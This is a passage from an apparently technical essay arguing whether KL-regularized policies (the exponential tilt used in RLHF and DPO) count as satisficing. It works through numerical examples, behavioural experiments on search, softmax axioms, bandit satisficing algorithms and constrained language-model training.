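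Their alternative is an agent that tries to maximize U but runs out of resources at a moment it cannot predict, and must then commit to whatever policy it has reached. An observer who sees only the result would think the agent had deliberately traded utility against cost. Formally, the agent prepares a solution for every possible penalty, as though working through them in order, and nature chooses which penalty applies without the agent knowing.

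If the penalties are KL costs, these solutions are the tilts at different inverse temperatures. An agent interrupted at the start would still have the reference policy, with a mean reward of 3.2. Interrupted later, it would have a mean reward of 4.4 at β = 0.1, 8.0 at β = 0.5 and 9.3 at β = 1. On this account, β measures how far the agent had got when it was interrupted, and the agent never had to choose it.

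It is hard to call this agent a satisficer. Simon's seller stops because he has an acceptable bid, while the interrupted agent stops because of something outside the decision, like a student who is still writing when the exam ends. The student would use another hour to improve her answer, whereas the seller would already have sold. The interrupted agent may also be left with answer A, which nobody in the story considers acceptable. Its result is below the maximum, like a satisficer's, but so is the result of anyone who tries to maximize and fails.

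Ortega and colleagues call their rejection-sampling algorithm "satisficing." Interrupted deliberation also leads to the tilt, but that alone does not make it satisficing.

The regress also applies only to agents that must work out their own best trade-off before acting. These include Matějka and McKay's decision maker, since their model assumes she finds her ideal investigation without effort. The regress doesn't affect an agent whose designers did the optimizing. For example, a chatbot that RLHF has trained towards the tilt doesn't have to solve for J each time it answers. The regress also doesn't favour satisficing as such. A seller who wanted the ideal acceptance price would have to decide how long to spend calculating it, and Simon's seller avoids this only because he makes do with a rough price.

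### A threshold that comes from optimizing

Being the solution to an optimization problem is not enough to disqualify the tilt as satisficing, because the threshold satisficer can be the solution to one too.

Suppose the chooser draws answers from the reference policy one at a time, pays a fixed cost c for each draw, and may continue for as long as she likes. Let V be what she can expect from continuing, net of the costs still to come. She cannot recover what she has already spent, so she should accept the answer in hand exactly when its reward is at least V. The value of continuing is then the expected value of the better of the next answer and V, minus the cost of the draw. Rearranged, this is

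c = the sum of π0(a)·max(r(a) − V, 0) over all options a.

V is called the reservation value. The right-hand side is the expected improvement over V from one more draw, so at the reservation value this improvement equals the cost of the draw.

Let c be 0.8. If V lies between 0 and 5, only B, C and D contribute to the sum, and the equation becomes

0.30·(5 − V) + 0.15·(8 − V) + 0.05·(10 − V) = 3.2 − 0.5·V = 0.8.

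The solution is V = 4.8, so the chooser accepts B, C and D and rejects A, as does the threshold satisficer with an aspiration level of 5. This rule takes two draws on average and earns a mean reward of 6.4, or 4.8 after draw costs of 1.6, which matches V. Holding out for C or D would take five draws on average and earn 8.5, or 4.5 after costs. Any cost per draw between 0.7 and 3.2 leads to the same choices.

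So exact optimization can produce a rule with a threshold, under which the chooser stops at the first option that reaches it and ignores differences above it. Anyone who denies that the tilt is satisficing because it maximizes J must say the same of this rule. Some theorists would accept that. For Artinger and colleagues, a satisficer does not optimize, so a seller who calculated his price would not be satisficing, while a neighbour who arrived at the same price by trial and error would be. That use of the word is coherent, but it depends on how a chooser arrived at a rule and so cannot distinguish one policy from another. Ortega and colleagues note that for any policy, someone can construct an objective that it optimizes.

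### Why one cost gives a cut-off and the other an exponential

The cost of the draws depends on the options only through p, the total chance that a draw ends the search. Suppose the chooser can accept each answer with any probability. Accepting B slightly more often changes her net payoff in proportion to B's reward minus V. If that difference is positive, she keeps gaining by accepting B more often until she always accepts it. If it is negative, she should never accept B. Accepting B only some of the time can be optimal only if its reward equals V, so the best rule is a cut-off.

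KL divergence, by contrast, gives each option its own penalty, which depends on how far the policy has already moved that option's probability. The penalty for choosing a is (1/β)·log(π(a)/π0(a)), and the average of these penalties over the policy's choices is the penalty term in J. For the tilt at β = 0.5, the penalties for each option are as follows.

| Answer | Reward | Density ratio | Charge | Reward minus charge |
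|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | −5.97 | 5.97 |
| B | 5 | 0.62 | −0.97 | 5.97 |
| C | 8 | 2.76 | 2.03 | 5.97 |
| D | 10 | 7.51 | 4.03 | 5.97 |

Once the charge is subtracted, all four answers are worth the same. If D were still worth more than the rest, the policy could raise J by choosing D more often, which would raise D's charge until the advantage was gone. A two-point difference in reward therefore needs a two-point difference in charge. Because the charge is a logarithm of the density ratio, the ratio has to be an exponential of the reward. The charge falls without limit as an answer's probability approaches zero, which is why the tilt never gives A zero probability.

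A logarithmic cost is not enough to produce the exponential. Suppose the chooser's cost were 1/β times the logarithm of the mean number of draws. This cost still depends only on p, so the best rule is still a cut-off, at the mean reward of her choices minus 1/β. In the example she would accept only C and D, for a mean reward of 8.5 and a cut-off of 6.5. Her net payoff would be 5.28. This is also her score on J, because the KL divergence for a fixed cut-off equals the logarithm of the mean number of draws. The tilt scores higher on J, at 5.97, because it can change each answer's probability by a different factor.

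An optimizer penalized for each draw therefore ends up with an aspiration level, above which it stops seeking more reward, but one penalized for KL divergence does not.

### A reward for every policy

There is a more basic problem with calling a policy a soft maximizer, because almost any policy fits the description. Take any policy π that gives every option positive probability, assume the reference policy does too, and define

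r̂(a) = (1/β)·log(π(a)/π0(a)).

Then π0(a)·exp(β·r̂(a)) is simply π(a), and Z is 1. So π is the exponential tilt of r̂, at whatever inverse temperature one likes.

Rafailov and colleagues used this identity in direct preference optimization (2023), an alternative to the usual form of RLHF that doesn't train a separate reward model. It treats the language model's log-ratio as an implicit reward. The Bradley–Terry formula turns differences in this reward into predictions of which of two answers a person will prefer, so any constant in the reward cancels. Training adjusts the model until the predictions fit the recorded preferences. The resulting model is by definition the reference model tilted by the implicit reward, so saying that it softly maximizes that reward adds no information about it.

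The identity also applies to satisficers. The threshold satisficer never gives answer A, so its implicit reward for A would be minus infinity, but a small error rate makes that reward finite. Suppose that one time in a hundred the satisficer ignores its threshold and takes the first answer the reference policy offers. At β = 0.5, its implicit reward is then −9.2 for A and 1.4 for each of B, C and D. Apart from the scale, this is Simon's two-valued payoff, so a satisficer that occasionally makes this error is exactly a soft maximizer of that payoff.

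The error reading has the same freedom. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any finite game, even when the payoffs are known, provided every action has positive probability and the researcher has enough freedom in choosing the noise. The result still holds if the noise terms are required to be independent across actions or to have the same distribution, but not if both are required. Haile and colleagues also cite a converse result by Steven Berry that, for given noise, the researcher can choose utilities that produce any set of choice probabilities. With Gumbel noise, these utilities are the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant.

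Ortega and colleagues similarly define an option's utility, up to a constant, as the negative of its decision complexity, which measures how hard it is to get from the reference policy to the final policy when that option is the outcome. This utility is (1/β)·log(π(a)/π0(a)) plus a constant, so it is the implicit reward again. They defend the definition by appealing to revealed preference, the idea in economics that a person's preferences are whatever her choices show them to be. On that definition, an agent that shifts probability towards an option has a higher utility for it, so none of its behavior could count as settling for less.

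We can therefore meaningfully ask whether a policy maximizes softly or satisfices only when something other than the policy fixes the reward. For Simon's seller, that reward is the money he is offered, and for a chatbot in standard RLHF, it is the reward model's score. The scale of the reward need not be fixed. As Pitis points out, we can infer only the product of the inverse temperature and the reward scale from choices, so the running example at β = 0.5 is equivalent to one with rewards between 0 and 1 at β = 5. But rescaling the rewards does not turn 0, 5, 8 and 10 into a two-valued payoff. Once the ratios between the reward differences are fixed, the tilt's log-ratios must rise in proportion to those differences, while the satisficer's must stay constant from B to D.

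## Tests that tell a soft maximizer from a satisficer

Even when the rewards are set independently of the choices, choices from a single menu can't distinguish a soft maximizer from a satisficer. Suppose three choosers repeatedly face the four answers. One accepts the first candidate whose reward meets a random threshold, which she redraws for each candidate. Another misjudges the answers with Gumbel noise, and the third maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0.5, all three choose A, B, C and D about 3, 18, 41 and 38 percent of the time.

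### What choice frequencies leave open

Adding menus helps only if something also limits how the satisficer searches. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, study a satisficer who inspects each menu in random order and takes the first option that reaches her threshold, or the best option if none does. They prove that she can reproduce any choice frequencies. Suppose every answer is good enough for her, so she always takes the first one she sees. If she sees A first 3 percent of the time, B 18 percent, C 41 percent and D 38 percent, her choice frequencies match the tilt's exactly.

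Requiring the same distribution of search orders for every menu doesn't rule out the tilt either. Aguiar and colleagues show that satisficers who meet this requirement can produce the same frequencies as random utility models, which include softmax. Kovach and Ülkü likewise show that their satisficer with a random threshold is a special case of random utility. Inferring rewards from behavior runs into a related problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that several reward functions can lead to the same observed behavior.

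But to imitate the tilt, a satisficer must see D first 38 percent of the time, although the reference policy produces it only 5 percent of the time. If D's reward rose, she would have to look at D sooner, even though she hadn't yet inspected it. A chooser who can do that already knows the rewards, so she doesn't need to search. The threshold satisficer in the running example takes its search order from the reference policy, which doesn't depend on reward. People may search in a similar way, at least at first. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose and found that the initial search was random with respect to value.

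### Watching people search

An observer who can count inspections can tell the three choosers apart more easily. The noisy maximizer looks at all four answers every time. The searcher who redraws her bar each round makes 7.5 draws on average, and her long searches are no more likely to end in a good answer than her short ones, because her chance of stopping at each answer is the same in every round. If she kept one random bar until she chose, she would average about 18 draws when she ended up with D and about 2 when she ended up with B, because only a high bar makes her wait. The KL penalty alone doesn't determine how many answers the third chooser inspects.

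Response time is a rough substitute for counting inspections. Changing the order of the options is another test. Moving D to the bottom of a list makes no difference to someone who reads the whole list, but a satisficer who reads from the top will miss D whenever an acceptable answer comes before it. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) derives two further predictions from satisficing. First, the chosen option should be the last one inspected, unless the chooser has inspected everything. A noisy maximizer who read the four answers in random order would choose the last one only a quarter of the time. Second, the value of the best option seen so far should predict whether the search continues.

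*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tested the idea on New York University undergraduates. Each option was an amount of money, written out in words as a string of 3 or 7 additions and subtractions, so finding its value took some effort. Each menu had 10, 20 or 40 options. In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option almost 38 percent of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round.

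The main experiment followed a design for recording provisional choices that Caplin and Dean (2011) had outlined in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*. Its 76 subjects could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. Their payment depended on what they had selected at a randomly chosen moment, which they learned only afterwards. They therefore had a reason to keep the best option found so far selected, and their changes of selection gave a partial record of the search.

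For 68 of the 76 subjects, the record fitted item-by-item search much better than random switching would. These subjects mostly moved from lower to higher amounts. For each kind of menu, Caplin and colleagues then estimated a reservation level, the amount at which subjects stopped looking. A rule of stopping at that level correctly described about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue when the options were simple and 78 percent when they were complex, compared with 50 percent for random stopping. A rule based on a fixed search time did badly, because subjects who found a high amount early stopped early.

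Caplin and colleagues also tested a soft-maximizer model, in which subjects inspect every option but misjudge each amount by an independent extreme-value error. This is the Gumbel model with a uniform reference policy. They fitted the size of the error separately for each kind of menu.

| Options | Operations per option | Estimated reservation level | Subjects missed the best option | Error model's prediction |
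|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $9.54 | 11% | 8% |
| 10 | 7 | $6.36 | 47% | 32% |
| 20 | 3 | $11.18 | 26% | 20% |
| 20 | 7 | $9.95 | 59% | 38% |
| 40 | 3 | $15.54 | 38% | 25% |
| 40 | 7 | $10.84 | 81% | 44% |

The error model underpredicts mistakes on every menu, and the gap is widest on the largest and most complex one. The fitted error on that menu has a standard deviation of $7.25, equivalent to an inverse temperature of about 0.18 per dollar, although the average option was worth only about $4. The model predicts a mean loss of $2.48 there, but subjects lost $8.30 on average. Errors this large should also have made subjects switch to worse options more often than they did.

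This is good evidence against a soft maximizer who reads everything and judges it badly, but weaker evidence against the tilt in general. About half the subjects searched from top to bottom and did worse when the best option was far down the screen. A tilt whose reference policy favoured the top of the screen could produce the same pattern in final choices, though it wouldn't explain why subjects mostly switched to higher-value options. Caplin and colleagues also let the fitted threshold vary at each decision, with a standard deviation they set at $1 rather than estimated, so the experiment doesn't measure how abruptly people become satisfied. Reutskaja and colleagues concluded that their own subjects used a stopping rule with features of both optimal search and satisficing.

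### Changing the menu

An experimenter who controls the rewards can tell the tilt from the threshold satisficer without watching the search. Suppose the experimenter adds 10 to every reward, so that A, B, C and D are worth 10, 15, 18 and 20. Every weight in the tilt is multiplied by exp(10β), which cancels, so the policy doesn't change. The satisficer with τ = 5 now accepts every answer, so it matches the reference policy and gives A half the time instead of never. If the experimenter subtracts 10 from the original rewards instead, no answer reaches 5 and the satisficer searches forever, while the tilt again stays the same. The tilt depends only on differences between rewards, so raising them all equally doesn't make it less selective.

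Another test keeps the original rewards and adds an answer E worth 20. E has a reference probability of 0.01, and the other four reference probabilities are scaled down by 1 percent. E's weight in the tilt is 0.01 × exp(10), or about 220, and the other four weights sum to about 19.6, so the tilt picks E about 92 percent of the time. The satisficer picks E with probability 0.01/0.505, or about 2 percent, because it gives E no extra weight for exceeding the threshold and E's reference probability is low.

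The third test rescales the rewards while keeping β at 0.5. Doubling the original rewards raises the tilt's share on D from 38 to 69 percent but doesn't change the satisficer, because the same three answers still reach 5. Halving the original rewards makes the soft maximizer less selective and the satisficer more selective. The tilt's share on D falls to 19 percent, while the satisficer picks D every time, because D is now worth exactly 5 and no other answer reaches the threshold.

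Another test is to offer a menu with no acceptable option, which works if the satisficer can remember what it has seen and fall back on the best. Aguiar and colleagues point out that such a satisficer chooses randomly only among acceptable options, and that it behaves like an ordinary maximizer when no option meets its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 9 and D is unavailable. The satisficer inspects A, B and C, finds none acceptable, and always chooses C, whereas the tilt chooses C about two-thirds of the time.

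### Why the tilt responds to differences

Pitis proves that any policy satisfying two conditions must be softmax, provided there are at least three options. (His full theorem has further axioms about lotteries and the value of a menu, but the form of the policy doesn't depend on them once the values of the options are given.) The conditions are:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
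- Monotonicity. An option with a higher value has a higher probability.

The proof is short. Write ψ(d) for the ratio of the probabilities of two options whose values differ by d. For any three options a, b and c,

π(a)/π(b) · π(b)/π(c) = π(a)/π(c).

If a is better than b by d₁ and b is better than c by d₂, then a is better than c by d₁ + d₂, so

ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

Suppose a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by k. A two-point advantage must then multiply them by k², and a half-point advantage by √k. Monotonicity extends this pattern to every advantage in between and makes k greater than 1. So ψ(d) = k^d, which is exp(β·d) with β = log k, and the policy is softmax. This argument needs a third option to link the other two. With only two options, any increasing function of the difference would satisfy the conditions.

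With a reference policy, the independence condition likewise applies to density ratios. In the running example, D is two points better than C, and its density ratio is 2.7 times as large. C is three points better than B, and its ratio is 4.5 times as large. Multiplying the two factors gives 12.2, the factor for the five-point difference between B and D.

The threshold satisficer breaks both conditions. It breaks monotonicity because B, C and D have the same density ratio. It breaks independence because the effect of a difference depends on where it falls. B is five points better than A, and D is five points better than B, so the tilt multiplies the density ratio by 12.2 in both cases. The satisficer never picks A and sometimes picks B, but it gives B and D the same density ratio.

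Luce's original version of independence, in which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, doesn't distinguish the policies. The satisficer's odds of C over D are 3 to 1 with or without E. Pitis suggests testing for constant odds as a practical check on whether softmax suits a problem, but the threshold satisficer also passes this test as long as both options are acceptable. The shift test therefore depends on Pitis's stronger version of independence, in which only differences count.

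Weakening monotonicity, so that a better option only has to be at least as likely as a worse one, adds just one solution to the equation, β = 0, which is the reference policy itself. A policy that gives every option some probability still can't respond only to differences and also level off above a threshold. But the theorem doesn't show that satisficing is a mistake, because Pitis offers the axioms as requirements on how an agent should choose, and a satisficer rejects the requirement that better options be likelier.

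Breaking the axioms doesn't make a policy satisficing either. Reinforcement learning systems often explore with an "ε-greedy" policy, which usually takes the best-looking action and otherwise takes a random one. Pitis notes that this policy violates both conditions. It treats all inferior options alike, however bad they are, but still singles out the best one. A satisficer would ignore differences among options that are good enough.

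### No temperature without a scale

The doubling test works only if β stays fixed, because the tilt depends only on the product of β and the rewards. Doubling what each answer is really worth, with β per dollar unchanged, doubles that product. Relabeling dollars as half-dollars doubles the reward numbers but halves β per unit, so the policy stays the same. The satisficer's $5 threshold likewise becomes 10 half-dollars, so its choices don't change either.

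For this reason, Pitis argues that any claim about the right temperature is meaningless until the reward scale is fixed. A KL coefficient of 0.1 is an inverse temperature of 10, at which the policy in the running example gives D almost every time. If the reward model recorded the same four rewards as 0, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.1, the same coefficient would produce a policy with a mean reward of only 4.4 on the original scale. He adds that tuning the reward scale and the KL coefficient separately in RLHF is redundant because only their ratio matters. So a low inverse temperature alone doesn't show that a tilt is satisficing.

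### Near-duplicates

The independence condition fails when options resemble one another. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally good responses, 10 of which are paraphrases of each other. A softmax policy with a uniform reference gives the paraphrases together about 91 percent of the probability and the distinct response about 9 percent, although there are only two distinct meanings. A threshold satisficer that drew uniformly from the 11 would do the same, so the example is a stronger objection to treating each wording as a separate option than to soft maximization.

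It also complicates the added-option test. Suppose the new answer is a reworded copy of D with its own reference probability of 0.05, and the probabilities of the existing answers shrink by 5 percent to make room. The two versions of D together then get 55 percent under the tilt, up from 38, and 19 percent under the satisficer, up from 10, even though the copy is no better than D. If the two versions had split D's original 0.05, neither total would have changed. The test therefore needs an added answer that differs in substance from the existing ones. Pitis describes a remedy from economics, the nested logit model, which groups similar options and applies the independence condition only within each group.

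### Aspirations that follow the menu

Simon's theory weakens the shift test because his chooser's aspiration level adapts. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, note that a house seller may raise her acceptable price even when the offers she sees fall just short of it. If every answer improved by 10, an adaptive satisficer might accept any answer for a while, notice how good the answers were, and raise its threshold from 5 to 15, after which it would choose exactly as it did before the shift. A policy that stays the same after a shift may therefore belong to a soft maximizer or to a satisficer that has finished adapting, and only choices made during the adjustment period would distinguish the two.

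When the options were simple, the students' estimated reservation level also rose with the size of the menu, from $9.54 for 10 options to $15.54 for 40. Caplin and colleagues show that in their model of optimal search, the level should fall as options take more effort to inspect but shouldn't depend on how many there are. They suggest that people may be following a rule of thumb, picked up in settings where they also learn more about what is available when the menu is larger.

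Theorists have proposed several thresholds that depend on the menu. In *Monotone threshold representations*, Frick (2016) allows the agent's choices to fall short of the maximum by an amount that depends on the menu, and classes this as a special case of Simon's theory. In *Satisficing Equilibrium*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2024) define a satisficer as someone who picks one of her top k actions, so her threshold is a rank. The table applies the tests to simple versions of these rules and to a rule that accepts anything worth at least half the best reward. All the satisficers draw from the reference policy and accept B, C and D on the original menu.

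| Change to the original menu | Share measured | Tilt | Threshold fixed at 5 | At least half the best reward | Within 5 of the best | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | D | 38% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Add 10 to all rewards | D | 38% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Double all rewards | D | 69% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Add E, worth 20 | E | 92% | 2% | 17% | 100% | 5% |
| None | C | 41% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
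| Raise C from 8 to 9 | C | 54% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Like the tilt, two of the adaptive satisficers pass the shift test, and one of them favours E even more strongly than the tilt does. So these two tests reliably identify a satisficer only when its threshold is fixed.

A threshold that adapts to the menu can also reveal a satisficer. When E is added, the rule that accepts half the best reward raises its threshold from 5 to 10 and rejects B and C, so D's share jumps from 10 to 83 percent. Under the tilt, a new option always takes probability from the existing ones, and D's share falls from 38 to 3 percent. No random utility model allows a new option to increase an old one's share. *Adaptive stochastic search* (Aguiar and Kimya, 2019) uses such differences to separate satisficing with a menu-dependent threshold from random preference maximization, even with limited data on choice frequencies.

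Raising C from 8 to 9 separates the tilt from every satisficer in the table, because C was already acceptable and is still not the best. According to Aguiar and colleagues, a defining feature of satisficing is that differences above the threshold don't affect behavior. The experimenter should measure the odds of C over D as well as C's share. If C's improvement led a satisficer to raise its threshold above 5, it would reject B and C's share would rise, but the odds of C over D would stay at 3 to 1 as long as both were acceptable. Under the tilt, those odds rise from 1.1 to 1.8. The test requires a search order that doesn't depend on reward, since a satisficer who noticed better answers sooner would also choose C more often.

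## When the aspiration is set for average reward

In these tests, β stayed at 0.5 while the menu changed. An agent could instead decide what average reward is good enough and adjust β until the policy reaches it. This is the best reply to the objection that the tilt has no aspiration level. On this view, the level applies to the policy's average reward rather than to each option, and β is only a means of reaching it.

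### Deriving the tilt from a target

Let T be the lowest average reward the agent will accept. Of all the policies whose mean reward is at least T, it wants the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy. With a multiplier β for the target and a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, the Lagrange function is

KL(π‖π0) − β · (mean reward − T) − λ · (sum of π(a) − 1).

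Setting its derivatives to zero gives the same condition as maximizing J did, that log(π(a)/π0(a)) must equal β·r(a) plus a constant. The solution is again the exponential tilt, but the inverse temperature β is now the multiplier on the target. It can't be negative, and it can be positive only if the mean reward is exactly T. If the reference policy already averages T or more, β is zero and the agent keeps the reference policy. Otherwise, β is the value at which the tilt averages T. This value is unique because the tilt's mean reward rises with β, at a rate equal to the variance of its reward.

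To check that this is the minimum, compare any other policy π with the tilt π_β:

KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖π_β) + β · (mean reward under π) − log Z.

The first term on the right is never negative, so if π meets the target, its divergence from the reference policy is at least β·T − log Z. This bound equals the tilt's divergence from the reference policy when the tilt's average reward is T.

For the four answers, any target up to 3.2 gives β = 0, a target of 4.4 gives β = 0.1, and a target of 8.0 gives β = 0.5. The highest possible average is 10, which requires always choosing D, and no finite β produces that policy. The multiplier β is also the rate at which the required KL divergence rises with the target. At a target of 8.0, raising the target by 0.1 adds about 0.05 nats.

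Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, define bounded rationality in two ways. A decision maker may maximize expected utility with limited resources, like an author who improves an article until the deadline. Or she may use as few resources as possible to reach a minimum expected utility, like a high-school student who does just enough work to pass a class. They treat the two definitions as equivalent because the same Lagrange multiplier solves both problems.

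The student sounds much more like a satisficer than the author does. But Gottwald and Braun explain satisficing with Simon's rule of taking the first option that meets a minimum requirement, while their formal definition sets a minimum for expected utility. An average suits the student, who can make up for a bad essay with a good one, better than it suits Simon's seller, who has only one house to sell.

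### Three agents and a better answer

The two definitions and the fixed-β tilt give the same policy on any one menu if their settings match. With the original four answers, an agent that fixes β at 0.5, one that uses all of a KL budget of 1.01 nats, and one that aims for an average reward of 8.0 all choose A about 3% of the time, B 18%, C 41% and D 38%. Their policies differ once the menu also includes answer E, which has a reward of 20 and a reference probability of 0.01.

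| Held fixed | New β | A | B | C | D | E | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 92% | 19.0 | 4.03 |
| KL budget of 1.01 nats | 0.24 | 11% | 23% | 24% | 13% | 30% | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| Average reward of 8.0 | 0.19 | 18% | 28% | 25% | 12% | 17% | 8.0 | 0.52 |

The fixed-β agent moves four times as far from the reference policy as before, because the extra reward is worth the extra penalty. The agent with a budget can't move any farther, but it still uses its whole budget, and its average reward rises. The new answer lets the agent with a target move only half as far from the reference policy as before, and it gives the worthless answer A much more often.

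The three agents also respond differently to the other menu changes. If every reward rises by 10, the reference policy averages 13.2, so the agent with a target of 8.0 follows it, as the threshold satisficer did, while the other two agents don't change their policies. If every original reward doubles, D's share falls from 38 to 8 percent for the agent with a target, rises to 69 percent for the fixed-β agent, and stays the same for the agent with a budget.

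Only the agent with a target therefore has an aspiration level in any useful sense, because the budget limits how far a policy may move regardless of the rewards. The writer in Gottwald and Braun's example would keep improving an already brilliant article if the deadline were a week away.

### Learning an action that is good enough

Researchers who study bandit problems set targets for average reward and call the result satisficing. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown rewards and learns about them by trying them. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) start with K actions whose rewards are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After t tries, no method has more than a t/K chance of having tried the best action. But an agent that works through the actions in order can expect to find one within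 ε of the top after about 1/ε tries, however many actions there are.

Thompson sampling, a popular method, does badly here. It draws one plausible set of rewards from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that set were correct. With a huge number of actions, that is almost always one the agent has never tried. Russo and Van Roy's satisficing version instead takes the first action worth at least 1 − ε. They measure success by discounted regret, the total shortfall from the best action, with each period counting α times as much as the one before. As the number of actions grows without limit, Thompson sampling's regret approaches 1/(2(1 − α)), while the satisficing version's is at most 1/√(1 − α) with a suitable ε. At α = 0.99, Thompson sampling's regret approaches 50, while the satisficing version's is at most 10.

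So far this is a threshold satisficer with a threshold near the top. Average reward becomes relevant when Russo and Van Roy ask which satisficing action an agent should aim to learn. They measure a target's difficulty by its mutual information with the unknown rewards, which is how much the agent must learn about the rewards to identify the target. Finding the best of a million equally promising actions takes 13.8 nats, while finding the first action within 0.05 of the top takes about 4.0, a figure that stays finite however many actions there are.

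The general version borrows from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that covers lossy compression. The goal in compressing a picture, for example, is to keep as little information as possible while holding the average error, or distortion, below a limit. For the bandit, the information is what the agent learns about the rewards, and the distortion is how far the target action falls short of the best one. Russo and Van Roy's rate-distortion function is the least information the agent needs to keep the average shortfall at or below d.

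This closely resembles the Lagrange problem above. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between the target policy for each possible set of rewards and the overall mix of those policies. That mix replaces the reference policy, and the agent also chooses it, like Matějka and McKay's decision maker. The reward target is the average reward of the best action minus d.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the agent compute its own target in every period. It minimizes the information it needs plus β times the average squared shortfall. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

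1. Average the current target policies over all the sets of rewards the agent considers possible. Call the result q(a).
2. For each possible set of rewards, make the probability of action a proportional to q(a) · exp(−β · (shortfall of a)²).

The second step is an exponential tilt of q in which the reward is minus the squared shortfall. Squaring penalizes near misses less, relative to larger misses, than an ordinary tilt does. An action 0.5 short of the best gets 25 times the penalty of one 0.1 short, instead of five times. But a smaller shortfall still gets a smaller penalty.

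In Blahut-Arimoto Satisficing Thompson Sampling, the designer sets β rather than the tolerated shortfall. Although the algorithm comes from a problem with an explicit limit, it therefore behaves like the fixed-β agent, and the shortfall it accepts depends on the environment. Arumugam and Van Roy reserve the term "satisficing actions" for targets that a designer specifies by hand and call the computed ones "target actions", despite the algorithm's name.

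A lax setting doesn't necessarily make such an agent random. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that expects three actions to be worth −1, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. As the penalty on information increased, the agent dropped the worst-looking action, then the middle one, until it always took the one that looked best. At very large penalties, it chose all three equally often, probably because the algorithm started from a uniform distribution and was stopped too early, since always taking the best-looking action requires no more information than choosing at random and has a higher expected reward.

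The clearest evidence that satisficing helps comes from Russo and Van Roy's simulation of a website choosing among 400 advertisements. Each advertisement's revenue depended on two features it could share with others and on its own individual effect. Among the advertisements with the best features, the satisficing agent looked for the first whose individual effect was within one point of the best. Over the first 50 periods, it earned an average of 1.21 per period across 2,000 trials, while Thompson sampling earned 0.67 and a satisficing agent that ignored the shared features earned 0.79. However, the successful rule applied a threshold to individual advertisements, so the result supports Simon's kind of satisficing more than the exponential form.

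Arumugam and Van Roy tested the exponential form directly on bandits with as many as 250 actions. With a small β the agent settled for less than the best, but with some larger values the easier target let it find the optimal policy sooner than Thompson sampling did.

In *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues distinguish this approach from other theories of limited rationality. They argue that in those theories the agent looks for the best policy within a resource limit, whereas here it deliberately learns a suboptimal policy because that requires less information. The difference is real when the agent must explore to get information, but when it already knows the rewards, both descriptions lead to the same tilt. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) extends the approach from actions to anything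 an agent might try to learn about its environment.

### Training a language model towards a target

Some methods for training language models fix the average reward. *Constrained PPO*, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, is based on the observation that a higher reward model score eventually stops meaning a better answer. An appendix to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. Researchers first train policies to maximize the reward model's score with no KL penalty, then compare those scores with those of a "gold" model that stands in for true quality to find a critical score, the "proxy point". They then use a Lagrange multiplier to train a policy to reach that score while staying close to the reference policy. This is the minimization that produced the tilt above, with T set at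 the proxy point.

Safe RLHF limits average harm instead. It uses one model to score an answer's helpfulness and another to score its harmfulness, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains. Training maximizes average helpfulness minus a KL penalty while keeping average harm below a limit. The solution tilts the reference policy toward answers with high r(a) − λ·c(a), where r is the helpfulness score, c is the harm score, and λ is the multiplier on the harm limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the thresholds in its version of constrained training as minimum performance requirements.

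*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which the multiplier rose while the model's average harm exceeded the limit and fell once the harm was below it. Pressure should ease in this way once a policy reaches its aspiration level. But this design sets a level only for harm, so the policy still maximizes helpfulness softly.

These averages run over prompts as well as answers, which weakens the case for calling the trained policy a satisficer. A single target has a single multiplier, so the optimal policy tilts its answers to every prompt with the same β. For example, say a training set has 1,000 prompts, each with the original four answers, and the target is an average of 8.0. If E becomes available for just one prompt, β falls only from 0.500 to 0.498, and the policy gives E about 92 percent of the time on that prompt. The developers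 have an aspiration level for the whole training run, but on each prompt their policy behaves almost exactly like the fixed-β tilt.

### What an average leaves open

An average-reward target also allows answers that are clearly not good enough. The threshold satisficer with an aspiration level of 5 never gives A, and its average reward is 6.4. A policy tilted to the same average stays closer to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 0.42 nats instead of 0.69, but it gives A 13 percent of the time.

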